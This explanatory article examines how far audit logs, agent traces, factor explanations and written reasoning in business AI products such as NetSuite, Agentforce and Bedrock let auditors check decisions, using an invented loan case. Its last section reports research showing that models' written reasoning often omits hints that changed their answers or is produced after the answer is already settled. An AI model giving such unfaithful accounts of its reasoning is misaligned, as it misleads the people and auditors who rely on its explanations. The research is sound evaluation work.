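# Transparency features in business AI products and how far they let users audit a model's reasoning

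## What are transparency features, and what does it take to audit a decision?

Business software now scores people or recommends decisions about them, such as whether to lend to an applicant, which candidates to interview or whose card payment to block. A transparency feature is a part of the same product that shows users something about how it reached a result. It may be a log of events, a paragraph of reasons, a chart of important factors or a rating of the model. Vendors advertise these features heavily. Salesforce, for instance, commits to "clear and understandable explanations" of its AI's predictions. How much an auditor could establish with such a feature depends on the kind of feature and on what counts as an audit.

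### The systems and the parties

Two kinds of system do this work, scoring models and agents. A scoring model takes a fixed set of inputs about a case, such as income, existing debt and payment history, and returns a number. The company sets a cut-off and uses the number either to decide the case or as one factor in the decision. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps using software tools. It can open documents, query a database, update a customer record and draft a letter.

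*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce and ServiceNow's agents. On most of these platforms, staff assemble an agent on a visual canvas, choosing what triggers it and what it may do. Once deployed, the agent often runs by itself. The index lists six products whose agents start in response to an event, such as a new email or a changed database entry, and finish the task with no person involved.

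Four parties matter to any decision made with such software. The vendor sells the product, the deploying company uses it to make or support decisions, the affected person is the applicant, employee or customer whom the decision concerns, and the auditor checks the decision. *Appendix A*, a list of roles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cautions that technology bought from outside may be complex or opaque, and that the vendor's tolerance for risk may differ from the buyer's. It also notes that affected people may never interact with the system.

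There is usually a fifth party, the developer of the language model. Nearly every agent in the index runs on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. HubSpot's Breeze agents run only on OpenAI models, which the software selects automatically. In their case study of Breeze, Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product of the platform and the business customer. Neither fully sees what the other contributed, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. So the company that has to answer to the affected person may well know the least about the model.

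In a hypothetical case, a bank buys lending software from a vendor, and a woman applies for a loan of 15,000 euros. A scoring model trained on the bank's past loans gives her a score of 583, below the bank's cut-off of 620. An agent, which the vendor built on another company's language model, then reads her payslips, her bank statements and a letter about a gap in her employment. It writes half a page recommending refusal and gives two reasons: high existing debt and a short time in her current job. A loan officer reads the page, looks at the score and confirms the refusal. The bank sends her a letter with those two reasons.

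Her refusal could therefore have come from the score, the agent's reading of her documents, or the officer's own judgement, and she cannot tell from the letter which of these contributed.

### Five kinds of feature

It helps to sort transparency features by what they are made of, since products often display several kinds in the same window.

*Records of events* are logs that software writes as things happen. They show which user or agent opened which file, which tool an agent called, what the tool returned, and when. A trace is a time-ordered record of an agent's steps, with the inputs and outputs of each. Oracle NetSuite, whose executives describe a "glass-box" approach in a sponsored VentureBeat article, keeps agents' actions in the same audit trail as employees' actions. In the loan example, these records would include the score, the documents the agent opened and the officer's click.

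*Text written by the model* includes the agent's half-page recommendation and its chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working towards its answer. Some providers hide the chain of thought and show a reasoning summary instead. Of the 30 agents in the index, 10 showed detailed traces of actions together with a visible chain of thought, and 6 showed summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool use. For many of the enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. Where a product mixes action traces with the model's reasoning, an auditor has to separate them. For example, "Opened payslip_march.pdf at 10:42" is logged by the software, while "I weighed her income against her debts" is generated by a language model, and whether that sentence matches what drove the output has to be tested by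 experiment.

*Computed factor lists* give the inputs that most affected a result, usually with a number for each. Software typically calculates these post-hoc explanations after the prediction, using a method separate from the model. The best-known method is SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide a result among the inputs that produced it. Companies often translate the top factors into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "existing debt too high". Mastercard's *Explainable AI* describes card fraud scores from 0 to 999 that come with reasons, so a payment might score 900, with the size of the transaction among the reasons. In the invented case, the officer might see a bar chart on which existing debt takes 48 points off the applicant's score and her short time in the job takes off 21.

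*Ratings of the model type* grade how understandable a whole class of models is. Pega makes customer-management software, and its training material *Model transparency* describes a recommended score from 1 (least transparent) to 5 for each type of model on its platform. Linear regression counts as more transparent than a neural network because it is simpler. A senior data scientist can set a minimum score for each business purpose, so a company can allow models in marketing that it bars from risk assessment. By default, the software allows every model for every purpose. The scores are meant for choosing models, and they are the same for every applicant the bank assesses with a given type of model, whether it accepts or refuses her.

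*Access to the model's internals* means access to its parameters and intermediate calculations. How useful this is depends on the model. If the bank scored applicants with a one-page table of points, anyone could add up her score by hand. Such a table is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. The internals of a large neural network are an enormous quantity of numbers that nobody can read directly, and a research field called mechanistic interpretability studies how to make sense of them. Customers of a platform like Breeze do not get access to these numbers.

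### Transparency, explanation and interpretability

People in the industry use "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" loosely, and the standard sources define them differently. The usual American reference is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), voluntary guidance that NIST is now revising after the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In its chapter on trustworthy systems, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), transparency concerns "what happened", explainability concerns "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it made that decision and what the result means to the user.

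IBM, which sells AI governance software, defines the terms differently. *What is AI transparency?*, an IBM explainer by Jonker, Gomstyn and McGrath, uses "transparency" for the broadest of the three ideas, which includes how the developer built the model and what data trained it. In Consumer Reports' *Transparency, Explainability, and Interpretability in AI/ML Credit Underwriting Models*, Stratyfy, a vendor of credit models, adopts another usage from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which modellers build interpretability in from the start and add explainability afterwards to models that aren't interpretable.

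| Source | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST | What happened in the system | How the system made a decision | Why it made the decision, and what that means to the user |
| Jonker and colleagues (IBM) | How the model was created, what data trained it, how it decides | How the model arrived at a particular result | How the model makes decisions overall |
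| Stratyfy, in Consumer Reports | Built into an interpretable model from the ground up | Post-hoc techniques on top of a "black box" | A feature of the modelling approach itself |

NIST suggests that a company can often deal with risks to interpretability by describing why the system made a particular prediction, so the agent's half page of reasons could count towards interpretability. Rudin would not count it, however well written, because a description leaves the model as opaque as before. Rudin's usage is more helpful to an auditor because it separates the description from the model being described. Interpretability then means a property of the model (or the study of how a model produces its outputs), an explanation is an account of a decision, and transparency is the broader question of how much information people can get about a system. NIST also warns that a transparent system is not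 necessarily accurate, secure or fair, although it is hard to find out whether an opaque one is.

"Explanation" has a more precise definition in legal scholarship. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, who include lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, looked at what US law already demands of human decision-makers. They define an explanation as a description, in terms a person can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. A general account of how the bank assesses risk would not qualify. A useful explanation also has to let an observer determine how far a given input influenced the output. They thought AI systems could generally meet this standard, though doing so would sometimes be burdensome. They also noted that humans are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons, so the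 loan officer's account of why he confirmed the refusal deserves some suspicion too.

### What makes a check an audit

The standard definition of an audit comes from quality management. ERA, the European Union's railway agency, reproduces it as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. The auditors must not be responsible for what they audit. The current international guidance, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), lists independence and an evidence-based approach among its seven principles. For AI, *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) adds that the assessment must aim at accountability, so that its result can have consequences.

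Auditing decisions like the loan means checking how the bank made them and whether they met a stated standard, using evidence that does not rest on the audited party's word alone. An officer who reads the agent's half page and finds it convincing has reviewed the case but not audited it, because everything he relied on came from the system he was checking.

Auditors vary in how independent they are, and the terms for this are inconsistent. ISO distinguishes first-party audits (the bank's own audit department examines the lending process), second-party audits (the bank examines its vendor) and third-party audits (a certifier or regulator examines the bank). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for an independent firm that the audited organisation hires. Birhane and colleagues call the same firm "internal" because it has a contract with its target, and reserve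 "external" for journalists, academics and advocacy groups without one. An auditor's access depends largely on its relationship with the target. A hired firm's contract can set the scope and access, but the target usually chose the firm and pays it. Auditors without a contract choose their own targets and typically struggle to get the information they need.

Much published work on AI auditing does not meet the definition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on audits of AI components joined into larger systems, as at the bank. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, over half of the documents did not identify the auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The review covered documents, many of them proposals, and practice inside regulated banks may be stricter.

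Agents add another difficulty because vendors can offer a second model to check the first. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading such arrangements on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor shares technology with what it audits, and whether anyone could tamper with the evidence undetected. The lowest grade is the one reported. A language model that audits invoices drafted by its own model family gets a zero on shared technology, since the two may have the same blind spots. A second model that checks the agent's loan recommendations would also get a zero if both came from the same family. The protocol also reserves the final opinion for a named human with the authority to withhold it.

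*AuditMAI* (2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant "artefacts" for answering concrete audit questions. Transparency features may serve as such artefacts, but a product can have many of them and still make decisions that nobody can audit. For example, the bank's software might show the officer a well-written page of reasons but keep no copy of the documents behind it. If the applicant complains a year later, an auditor can't check the reasons against those documents.

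### Five questions to ask of a decision

An auditor who takes up the refused loan needs answers to these:

1. What data went in?
2. Which version of the model, and which rules, applied?
3. What did the system do?
4. Why did it give this result and not another?
5. Does it treat like cases alike?

The list overlaps with one from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. *What goes into an explanation?* names six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. It separates explanations of process, which cover whether the company followed good practice in building and running the system, from explanations of outcome, which cover what happened in a particular decision. It lists auditors as an audience for both.

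To answer the data question, an auditor needs the application form, anything the bank bought from a credit bureau, and every document the agent opened, all as they stood when the decision was made. The ICO notes that people need this information to challenge a decision based on incorrect or irrelevant data. The auditor also needs to know what relevant data was left out. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a lender that refuses a loan without checking the credit report.

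Versions and rules matter because the parts of the system change independently. The bank can move its cut-off from 620 to 600, the vendor can rewrite the agent's instructions, and the model developer can replace the language model. An auditor who reruns the case six months later on the current software may be testing a different system from the one that refused the applicant. The auditor also wants to know the order of the steps, including whether the score or the documents came first, as well as which tools the agent called, whether any call failed, and what the officer had on the screen when he confirmed the decision.

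All of this concerns events that took place, so a good enough record can in principle settle it. The question of why the bank refused her is different. Doshi-Velez and colleagues list three things an observer may learn from an explanation: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases got different decisions or two different-looking cases got the same one. The second concerns something that never happened, so even a complete log of her application doesn't contain the score she would have had with two more years in her job. To find that score, someone has to run the model again with the altered input or understand the model well enough to work it out.

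An auditor checking for equal treatment has to look beyond a single applicant's file. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that a bank may properly consider income, and even let it decide the matter, but one that weighs income heavily for one applicant and lightly for a similar applicant is not a predictable or trustworthy lender. The bank could give sensible reasons for refusing each applicant. The inconsistency appears only when the auditor compares many decisions, including approvals, so she needs the bank's data on people who never complained.

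## What do audit logs and agent traces record?

An auditor's first three questions about the refused loan are what data went in, which versions and rules applied, and what the system did. These questions concern events, so logs and traces are the obvious place to look for answers. Vendors often claim that these records also show why an agent decided as it did. Readers can check that claim against the documentation for NetSuite, Salesforce Agentforce and Amazon Bedrock Agents, which lists what each product records.

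### NetSuite's audit trail

NetSuite, an Oracle company, sells cloud software for keeping a business's accounts, orders, customer records and staff data. In its sponsored "glass box" article in VentureBeat, NetSuite claims that staff can trace an AI's decision, such as bringing a payment forward, to the precise "inputs and logic" behind it. It bases this claim on the audit trail that agents share with employees.

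That audit trail is much older than the agents. Oracle's *Auditing Primary Data and Configuration Changes in NetSuite* describes it as a ready-made search through "system notes", short entries the software writes when a record changes. According to Oracle's *System Notes Overview*, each note holds the date and time, who made the change, the interface they used, the type of change, the field, and its old and new values. No user, script or app can edit a note. If the bank kept its loan files in NetSuite, a note might show that the loan officer changed the "Decision" field from "Pending" to "Refused" at 11:07 on 14 March.

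A system note is good evidence of who changed what, but it has no field for what the officer or an agent read beforehand, or for the logic behind the change. The "inputs and logic" mentioned in the sponsored article would have to come from another record.

It may also be hard to tell from a note whether an AI was involved. The "context" field records how a change was made. In March 2026, Oracle's *Available Context Values* included the user interface, file imports, workflows and nine kinds of script, but had no entry for AI agents. Companies can also connect an outside assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to NetSuite. According to an Oracle setup guide, the assistant then works under an employee's login and within that employee's role, so its changes presumably appear under the employee's name.

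The connection has its own log, which records the time, duration, status, user's email address, HTTP status code, method and URL path of each request, according to Oracle's *Connect to the NetSuite AI Connector Service*. The listed fields don't include the content of the request or the data returned. To separate an employee's edits from her assistant's, an auditor would probably have to match this log against the system notes by time.

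NetSuite began rolling out its new AI version, NetSuite Next, to customers in the US and Canada in July 2026, according to ERP Today's *Oracle Begins NetSuite Next Rollout; Ask Oracle Moves into ERP Workflow*. NetSuite's newest announcement, carried by Estado de Minas as *NetSuite avança em sua visão de uma suíte autônoma* (2026), introduces a tool for building agents and a workspace that monitors their activity and raises alerts when a run goes wrong. The announcement still cites system notes as the way to trace changes to records.

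NetSuite Next also includes Ask Oracle, an assistant that answers questions about a company's data. In *NetSuite Unveils NetSuite Next* (2025), Oracle promised reasoning that explains the "how" and "why" behind every response. For the current release, 2026.2, NetSuite describes a Show Explanation button that shows users how the assistant produced a response. NetSuite's product page, *Ask Oracle*, says the assistant cites its data sources and lets users see "related data and reasoning".

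It is unclear how much detail the "Show Explanation" button in Ask Oracle gives. In August 2026 a member of a forum for NetSuite professionals asked whether it names the saved search, shows the query or links to individual transactions. The member had found nothing about this in Oracle's help pages, and the post, *What does Ask Oracle's "Show Explanation" actually show?* (2026), had no answer. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, gives more detail about a similar panel in Amazon Quick. When a user asks about a dataset, the panel names the data used, lists assumptions, explains the calculation in words and as a formula, and shows the database query behind each number. Anyone with access to the data could rerun that query to see whether it returns the same number.

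### Agentforce's step records

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents, many of which answer customers' questions. In November 2025, Salesforce launched a set of tools for monitoring these agents, called Agentforce Observability. At the launch, it warned that agents often become "black boxes" once they handle real transactions, and said the tools reveal "exactly how agents make decisions". Gary Lerhaupt, who leads this work at Salesforce, told VentureBeat that the tools capture "the full telemetry and reasoning behind every agentic interaction", where telemetry means data that software sends out about its own operation.

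The tools draw on a set of linked tables called the Session Tracing Data Model. A session contains interactions, and an interaction contains steps. Salesforce's *AI Agent Interaction Step DMO* lists every field in the record of one step. These are the ones that matter most to an auditor:

| Field | What it holds |
| --- | --- |
| Step type and name | Whether the step was a user's input, a call to a language model or a function, and which action it performed |
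| Input and output | The data that went into the step and the data that came out |
| Variables before and after | The state of "relevant" variables at the start and end of the step |
| Error text | Details of the problem, if the step ran into one |
| Timestamps | When the step started and finished |
| Previous step and session | Links that put the steps in order |
| Model request, response and generation IDs | Pointers to separate records about the call to the language model |

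The two variable fields are especially useful for finding where to start reading a long trace. If "recommendation" is blank before step six and holds "refuse" after it, then step six set the recommendation. The step record has no dedicated field for the language model's version, so an auditor would need to follow the IDs to the records of the model call and look for it there. In runs with several agents, the field for the responsible agent sometimes stays at "NOT_SET", for example when one agent coordinates several others within a single interaction.

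Salesforce has extended the tools since the launch. The company's *Your Agents Are Getting More Capable. Is Your Observability Tooling Keeping Up?* describes a session view that shows where in the run each error happened, and a trace that follows a task handed from one agent to another. Starting in August, the view was also due to highlight the passage that the agent had retrieved from a source document. Salesforce no longer charges Agentforce customers extra for the standard tracing and dashboards.

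### The order of events in a Bedrock trace

Amazon Bedrock Agents is an AWS service with which developers build agents on a choice of language models. AWS's *Track agent's step-by-step reasoning process using trace* documents its traces in more detail than most business products offer. The core of a run is a loop:

1. The software sends the model a prompt. The trace holds its full text, the name of the model and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words.
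2. The model returns text, and the trace keeps the raw version.
3. If the text asks for a tool, the software calls it. The trace gives the tool's name and the value of every parameter, or the search query if the agent is looking something up in a document store.
4. The tool's result comes back as an "observation". For a document search, this includes the passages found and the location of each file.

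The agent then either repeats the loop or gives its final answer. According to AWS's *OrchestrationTrace*, each event holds only one such item, so even a short run produces several events. The trace may also include a "rationale", which the model writes, so it has to be judged as the model's account of itself. Other traces cover the initial check of the user's request, the final shaping of the answer, failed steps, and guardrails, which filter content such as banned topics or personal data. Every part of the trace includes the agent's version number.

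AWS later renamed this product Bedrock Agents Classic and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing agents still run but get no new models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* directs customers to a successor, AgentCore, and promises "persistent, end-to-end tracing of all agent actions" there.

### The loan application in a trace

Suppose the vendor built the bank's lending agent on Bedrock and switched the trace on. A shortened trace of the woman's application might contain these events (all details are invented):

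| Event | Content | Audit question it helps with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | The agent's instructions, her application form, her score of 583; the model's name and settings | Data; versions and rules |
| Tool call | "list_debts", with the parameter status = "all" | What the system did |
| Observation | Three debts totalling 21,400 euros, including a car loan of 9,000 euros with the status "repaid" | Data |
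| Document search | "payslips, bank statements, employment letter" | What the system did |
| Observation | Passages from two payslips, a bank statement and the letter, with file locations | Data |
| Model output | Half a page that recommends refusal because of high existing debt and a short time in her job | What the system did |

The tool call used the parameter "all" instead of "open", so the total includes a loan that she has already paid off. Her actual debts are 12,400 euros. One of the two reasons in her refusal letter is therefore based on a wrong figure, and an auditor with the trace could find that out in a few minutes.

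The trace records the agent's data well, preserving the passages it retrieved even if somebody later changes the files. It doesn't cover the inputs of the scoring model, which ran earlier in another system, and if the agent never retrieved a document, the only sign is that the document is missing from the trace. The trace also records the agent's version, its instructions and the language model, but not the version of the scoring model. The cut-off of 620 would appear only if someone had put it in the prompt. The trace gives a nearly complete account of what the agent did. The officer's confirmation would be in the bank's own log, but neither it nor the trace would show whether he read the half page before he clicked.

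An auditor can't tell from a single trace whether the bank treats like cases alike, though thousands of traces would provide data to compare. The trace also doesn't show why the agent recommended refusal. The inflated debt total may have been the reason. But the observation listed the car loan as "repaid", so the model may have ignored that loan, and it may simply have followed the low score in the prompt.

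### Between the input and the output

A trace records the text sent to a language model and the text it returns. In between, the model converts the input into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, typically involving billions of parameters. The result is a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, several hundred times for half a page. None of the fields in the Agentforce and Bedrock documentation described above contains those intermediate numbers.

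Different computations can produce the same log entry. For example, the agent might follow one of two rules. Rule A refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of annual income, and rule B refuses anyone with less than a year in their current job. The applicant earns 40,000 euros a year and has been in her job for eight months. Her debts were recorded as 21,400 euros, or 53.5% of her income, so either rule would refuse her and the logged inputs and outputs would be identical. With the correct figure of 12,400 euros, or 31%, rule A would approve her and rule B would still refuse her. An auditor can therefore learn from the log that the debt figure was wrong, but can't tell whether the error caused the refusal without knowing which rule the agent followed.

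More logs would help in this toy case, since a single refusal of an applicant with low debts and a new job would rule out rule A. But a real language model has more than two candidate rules, and its inputs are pages of text that almost never recur with only one fact changed. So the auditor generally has to rerun the model on an altered input, which the log alone doesn't let her do.

The variable fields in Agentforce have the same limit. They can show that the recommendation came from step six, but if step six was a call to a language model, they don't show why the model made it.

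Steps that run ordinary code are easier to audit. The function that added up the applicant's debts follows written instructions, so an auditor with the inputs and the right version of the code can work out exactly why it returned 21,400. Brian Chess, who runs technology and AI at NetSuite, told VentureBeat that "code is auditable", and this is also true of code that a language model has written. If Ask Oracle answers a question by writing a database query, and the company keeps the query, anyone can check it. The record still doesn't show why the model wrote that query and not another. This may matter little when an agent drafts queries and ordinary software computes the answer, but it matters a lot when an agent reads a letter about an employment gap and forms a view of the applicant.

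### Faults that a trace can reveal

Even so, many agent errors happen outside the model call or show clearly in its input or output. The wrong filter on the debt search is one example, and a missing document is another. If the document search had returned the payslips but not the employment letter, the auditor would see that the agent assessed the gap in the applicant's employment without her explanation of it.

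Tool errors are even easier to check. Agentforce stores the error text with the step, and Bedrock records the reason a step failed in a separate trace. If a request to the credit bureau timed out and the agent wrote its recommendation anyway, the order of events would show it. An auditor can check permissions in a similar way, since the tool calls show which files the agent requested. If the agent opened the applicant's insurance claims, the auditor can check whether its role allowed this at the time. Bedrock's guardrail trace also records whether a filter intervened.

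Ryan Teeples of 1-800Accountant, an accounting firm that tested Salesforce's tools before launch, told VentureBeat that they helped his company diagnose issues "that would've otherwise gone undetected". A pilot customer's statement at a product launch is weak evidence of how well the tools work in general, but the claim is believable for faults that appear in a log.

*NetSuite, AI agents and the new audit assurance gap* (Anthony, 2026) reports remarks by Josh Robinson, chief audit executive at the space-station company Vast Space, at a conference held by the software vendor Workiva. Robinson would apply two old internal audit tests, completeness and accuracy, to each step of an agent's work. For the debt search, that means checking whether the tool returned all of her debts and whether each amount and status was right. He also said that agents have removed the evidence of employees' judgement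 that auditors once found in handwritten notes, tick marks, emails and Slack messages. A trace lets auditors test the steps again, but it does much less to replace the notes, because an agent's judgement happens in the model calls.

### Collection, retention and export

All this assumes that somebody collected and kept the trace. Bedrock Agents Classic returns the trace with the agent's response, and only if the developer has enabled it. A bank that wants to consult the trace a year later should plan to store it itself. In Agentforce, an administrator has to turn on data collection in the setup menu. NetSuite lets administrators choose whether to save the history of automated workflows, and one option saves it only during testing.

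Retention periods can be short. NetSuite keeps its log of requests from outside AI assistants available for 21 days in live accounts and 7 days in test accounts. If an applicant gets a refusal letter after a week and complains two weeks later, the 21 days have already passed.

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the vendor's screens will want to export the data. The common format is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for passing traces and similar data between monitoring tools. AgentCore supports it, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025) names Datadog, Dynatrace and Langfuse among the outside tools that can receive the data. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes an OpenTelemetry interface for Agentforce that returns one session per request, and only sessions that began in the previous 72 hours. To export several sessions, a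 customer has to fetch a list of them through another service and then request each one. A bank whose agent handles 2,000 applications a day would need 2,000 requests a day, subject to Salesforce's usual rate limits, and if its export script failed over a long weekend, it could miss the 72-hour window for some sessions.

The 72 hours apply only to this interface. The underlying data stays in Data 360, Salesforce's data platform, where customers can query the tables directly, and the session view now allows bulk downloads. An auditor who arrives six months later may still be able to get records, depending on how long the bank has kept the tables and whether it gives her access.

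She should also check that an export is complete. The interface returns only what the requesting user is allowed to see under the company's data rules, so an export from an account with narrow rights could be incomplete. Salesforce's instructions also describe software that can "transform and enrich" the data on its way to an outside tool. This is useful for monitoring, but the tool's copy may differ from the original.

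### Scores from a second model

The dashboards in Agentforce Observability combine recorded events with judgements, and the two are easy to confuse. The count of failed steps comes from the log, but the "deflection rate", meant to measure how many requests the agent resolved without passing them to a human, used to be inferred from simple signals in the conversation. Salesforce admits that a customer's "thank you" might have counted as a success even if the agent had not solved the problem.

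A language model now reads the whole session and decides whether it counts as deflected or abandoned. The model follows a prompt that customers can inspect and edit to fit their own definition of success. Scores for the quality of an agent's answers work the same way, and customers can add their own, for example for tone or sentiment.

This is probably an improvement for a manager who wants to know how the agent is doing, and a visible prompt is better than a hidden one. But the dashboard figure is a second model's rating, whose reliability someone would have to test separately, and the company under audit may have written the prompt behind it. An auditor would need the wording of the prompt for each period, the judging model's name, and a sample of sessions to score by hand. If the bank edited the prompt in June so that any refusal with a polite explanation counted as a resolved request,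 the July figures could improve without any change in how the agent treated applicants.

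## Does a model's written reasoning show how it decided?

A trace doesn't show what happens inside a call to a language model. To explain that step, most products can offer only the model's own written account of its reasoning, such as the agent's half page recommending refusal in the loan case. This account may not match the process that produced the output. Researchers call the degree of match faithfulness, and the results of their tests depend a good deal on which text they examined and how hard the task was.

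### Three texts called "reasoning"

Products use the word for three texts with different origins. The examples in this table are invented:

| Text | Who writes it | What it might contain in the loan case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | The model, while it works towards its answer | "Score 583, below 620. Debts 21,400 on income of 40,000, over half. Eight months in the job. Refuse." |
| Reasoning summary | The provider's software, often a second model, working from the chain of thought | "Assessed the applicant's debts against her income and considered her employment" |
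| Rationale | The model, as part of its answer to the reader | The half page, with high debt and a short time in the job as its two reasons |

In this example, the score comes first in the chain of thought but is missing from the half page the loan officer reads, so he couldn't tell it had been left out.

AWS's *Rationale* defines the "rationale" in a Bedrock trace as the reasoning that the agent "uses to justify" calling a tool or searching a document store. It therefore concerns single steps, such as fetching a loan applicant's debts, and not necessarily the final recommendation. A sentence like "I need her debts to judge whether she can afford the loan" would be a sensible justification for the debt search whatever led the model to make it.

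### What the providers return

The developer of the language model decides which of the three texts a customer can get. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide to its o3 and o4-mini models, states that users see reasoning tokens only in summarised form, "for safety". (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.) In one of the guide's samples, a developer asks for a joke and the model uses 128 of its 148 output tokens on reasoning. The summary field comes back empty because the developer hadn't requested a summary. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?* also quotes the company's documentation as saying that developers have to opt in to summaries.

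Even then, the API may not return a summary. In another thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers complained that summaries they had requested were missing. Someone who appeared to be on OpenAI's staff replied that this was "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the request includes tools. Agents work by calling tools, so the summaries would have been missing where business customers most needed them. The same person mentioned an improved process for the GPT-5 models.

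Anthropic is stricter in one respect, since no setting returns the raw chain of thought, according to its *Thinking*. Customers get a summary written by a different model from the one they called, and newer Claude models return empty text unless customers request the summary. Customers pay for the full reasoning either way. Each response also includes an encrypted copy of that reasoning, so a bank could archive the full reasoning behind a refusal but couldn't read it. Anthropic's servers decrypt the copy when the conversation continues.

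Anthropic claims that its summaries preserve "the key ideas" of the reasoning, but customers can't check this without the original. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* notes that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Customers can still get the full reasoning from some models, mainly those they can download and run themselves. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the unedited text from its downloadable gpt-oss models, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models don't offer this. A bank that ran gpt-oss on its own servers could store every chain of thought.

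In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often a reasoning summary comes back empty on a demanding task. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to write an assessment and predict whether the Court had found a violation. The summary was empty in 50% of cases with plain instructions, 20% with a legal expert's step-by-step method, and 7% with instructions built on the Court's own guide. The model had still reasoned, since the researchers were billed for an average of about 1,700 to 3,550 hidden tokens per case, more than the visible answers contained. They declined to grade the summaries they received because they considered a summary at most a compressed and possibly unfaithful digest of the reasoning.

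They graded the visible assessments instead, which correspond to the agent's half page. Three senior law students rated how thoroughly each one covered the necessary legal steps. The expert's method raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but the share of correct predictions fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case out of 22. Always answering "violation" would also have scored 77%. Twenty-two cases are too few to rule out a link between good argument and good prediction. Still, these results give a loan officer no reason to take a well-argued half page as a sign of a sound recommendation.

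### Planting a hint

Nobody can read a large model's reasons directly, so researchers usually test whether its written reasoning is faithful by introducing a known influence on its answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the answer switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. The "reveal rate" is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning mentions the hint.

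In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed that hidden cues often determined models' answers, while the models' chains of thought left out the cues and gave other reasons. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from Anthropic, extended the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) recount in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that models still rarely mentioned the hints, even where the hints had clearly influenced their answers. Providers have since replaced the models in both papers several times, but the test is still useful, and a deploying company can run it without access to the model's internals.

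Suppose the bank takes 200 old applications and adds one sentence to each file: "The branch manager expects a refusal here." The agent's recommendation changes from approval to refusal in 40 of them, and 8 of those 40 half-page explanations mention the manager, a reveal rate of 20%. The other 32 cite debts, short employment and other facts that were already in the file when the agent recommended approval. Models choose their words with some randomness, so a few of the 40 would have changed anyway. The bank should therefore also run the unaltered files twice to see how many recommendations change by chance.

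A half-page explanation that doesn't mention the manager omits a cause of the model's decision. An explanation that does mention him passes the test, but it might still omit an influence that nobody planted.

### Answers that come before the reasons

A hint test checks whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines at what point in its chain of thought a model settles on an answer. The study used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two large models whose internals are open to researchers, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The easier set mostly calls for recall, while the harder one contains graduate-level problems in biology, chemistry and physics.

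Researchers tried to predict the model's final answer at each point in its chain of thought in three ways. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the answer from the model's intermediate numbers. They also cut the text short and made the model answer at once. Finally, they had another language model read the text so far and report whether it had reached an answer.

On the easier questions, the first two methods could often predict the model's answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the model's answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's reading stayed the same throughout. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning.

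They also measured how far the probe and the reader of the text diverged in what they gained from each stretch of reasoning. A value near zero means that the text and the internal state moved together:

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the gap nearly disappeared on hard questions, where the model seems to have worked out its answer as it wrote. For GPT-OSS, the gap only halved, so a hard question does not guarantee that it will close. The study also found that passages in which the model reconsiders or backtracks are probably genuine. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to the easier questions, these passages were about twice as common per step when the probe had not been confident throughout.

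A model that settles on an answer early may still state its real reasons. It could decide to refuse an applicant because of her debts and then write three paragraphs about them. But a reader can't tell whether the written reasoning led to the answer or came after it, and Boppana and colleagues warn that in such cases the text may be an unreliable basis for "auditing why a decision was made".

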